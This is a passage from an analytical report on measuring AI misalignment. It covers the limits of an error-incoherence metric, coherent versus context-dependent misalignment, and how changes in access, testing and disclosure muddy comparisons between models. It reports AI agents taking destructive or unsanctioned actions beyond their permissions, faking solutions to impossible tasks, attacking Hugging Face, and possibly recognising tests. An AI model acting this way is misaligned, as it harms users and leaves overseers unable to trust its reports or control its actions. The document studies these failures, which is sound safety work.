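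One reason not to rely too heavily on this inference is that error-incoherence depends on the failure rate. For a single pass-or-fail test, it equals one minus the failure rate, so a model that fails less often automatically looks more random. If a model fails one test 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, its error-incoherence over both tests is 0.32. If a better model halves both failure rates, the figure rises to 0.66, although the total variance has barely changed. The figure rises because the better model has lost most of its consistent errors, not because it has become more erratic. This effect could explain some of the results on model size, but not the result on length, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally successful.

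A second problem is that a wrong answer to a science question reveals little about goals. A model may give the same wrong answer every time because it learned a false fact, while an agent with a consistent bad aim may use a different method each time, or act on the aim only when it sees an opportunity. The measure also counts only departures from the target, so it would count no error for an agent that passed a test by cheating, or for a disloyal vizier who was still waiting for his chance.

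The models in the study date from 2025, and some later behaviour looks systematic rather than random. Hundreds of agents converged on the attack on Hugging Face and mostly gave the same reason for it. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Mythos Preview started from many different crashes, yet almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. These runs were successes rather than errors, but they suggest that a capable agent may repeatedly find the same effective shortcut when one exists.

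Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview's reckless acts were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, and it found no sign of a separate hidden goal. That puts the acts between accident and disloyalty, like those of an employee who breaks the safety rules that keep him from meeting a deadline.

Anthropic draws a related distinction between coherent misalignment, which influences most of what a model does, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It considers the coherent kind more dangerous because such a model is more likely to act when it gets its best opportunity, and could combine many small actions into something serious. But coherent misalignment is easier to find because it shows up in more situations. Context-dependent misalignment might go undetected through extensive testing and still appear every time its triggering situation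 occurs.

### What else changed between models

Newer models differ from older ones in more than capability, most clearly in how people use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more access and less supervision, so a count of incidents reflects both the model's behaviour and the company's decisions. Isolating the effect of capability would require giving the older and newer models the same permissions and work. Anthropic came close by taking records of real coding sessions in which one of the two models had done something destructive, and having each model choose the next action from just before that point. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than the older model, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

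Tests also change, often because they become too easy for newer models, and they may miss important failures. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The worst behaviour appeared later, in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in automated tests. People are most likely to give a highly capable model this kind of session, so the tests may understate its failures more than an older model's. The problem is worse when a model recognises that it is being tested.

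Some apparent misconduct comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during one AISI exercise. According to OpenAI's account, the testers had given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. AISI named this as a possible contributing cause. A more capable agent can do more with an ambiguous permission, so the same vague instruction may lead to a more serious incident.

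Disclosure has also changed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, introduced a process for investigating and reporting such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. More public reports in late 2026 than in 2025 could therefore mean more misconduct, more openness, or both.

Finally, few studies test people in the same situations as AI systems. Researchers have compared how readily people and language models carry out dishonest instructions, but the rates above have no human baseline. For example, Mythos Preview faked a solution in 13.3% of the impossible desktop tasks. That rate would be alarming if 1% of office workers did the same under the same pressure, but less so if 20% did.
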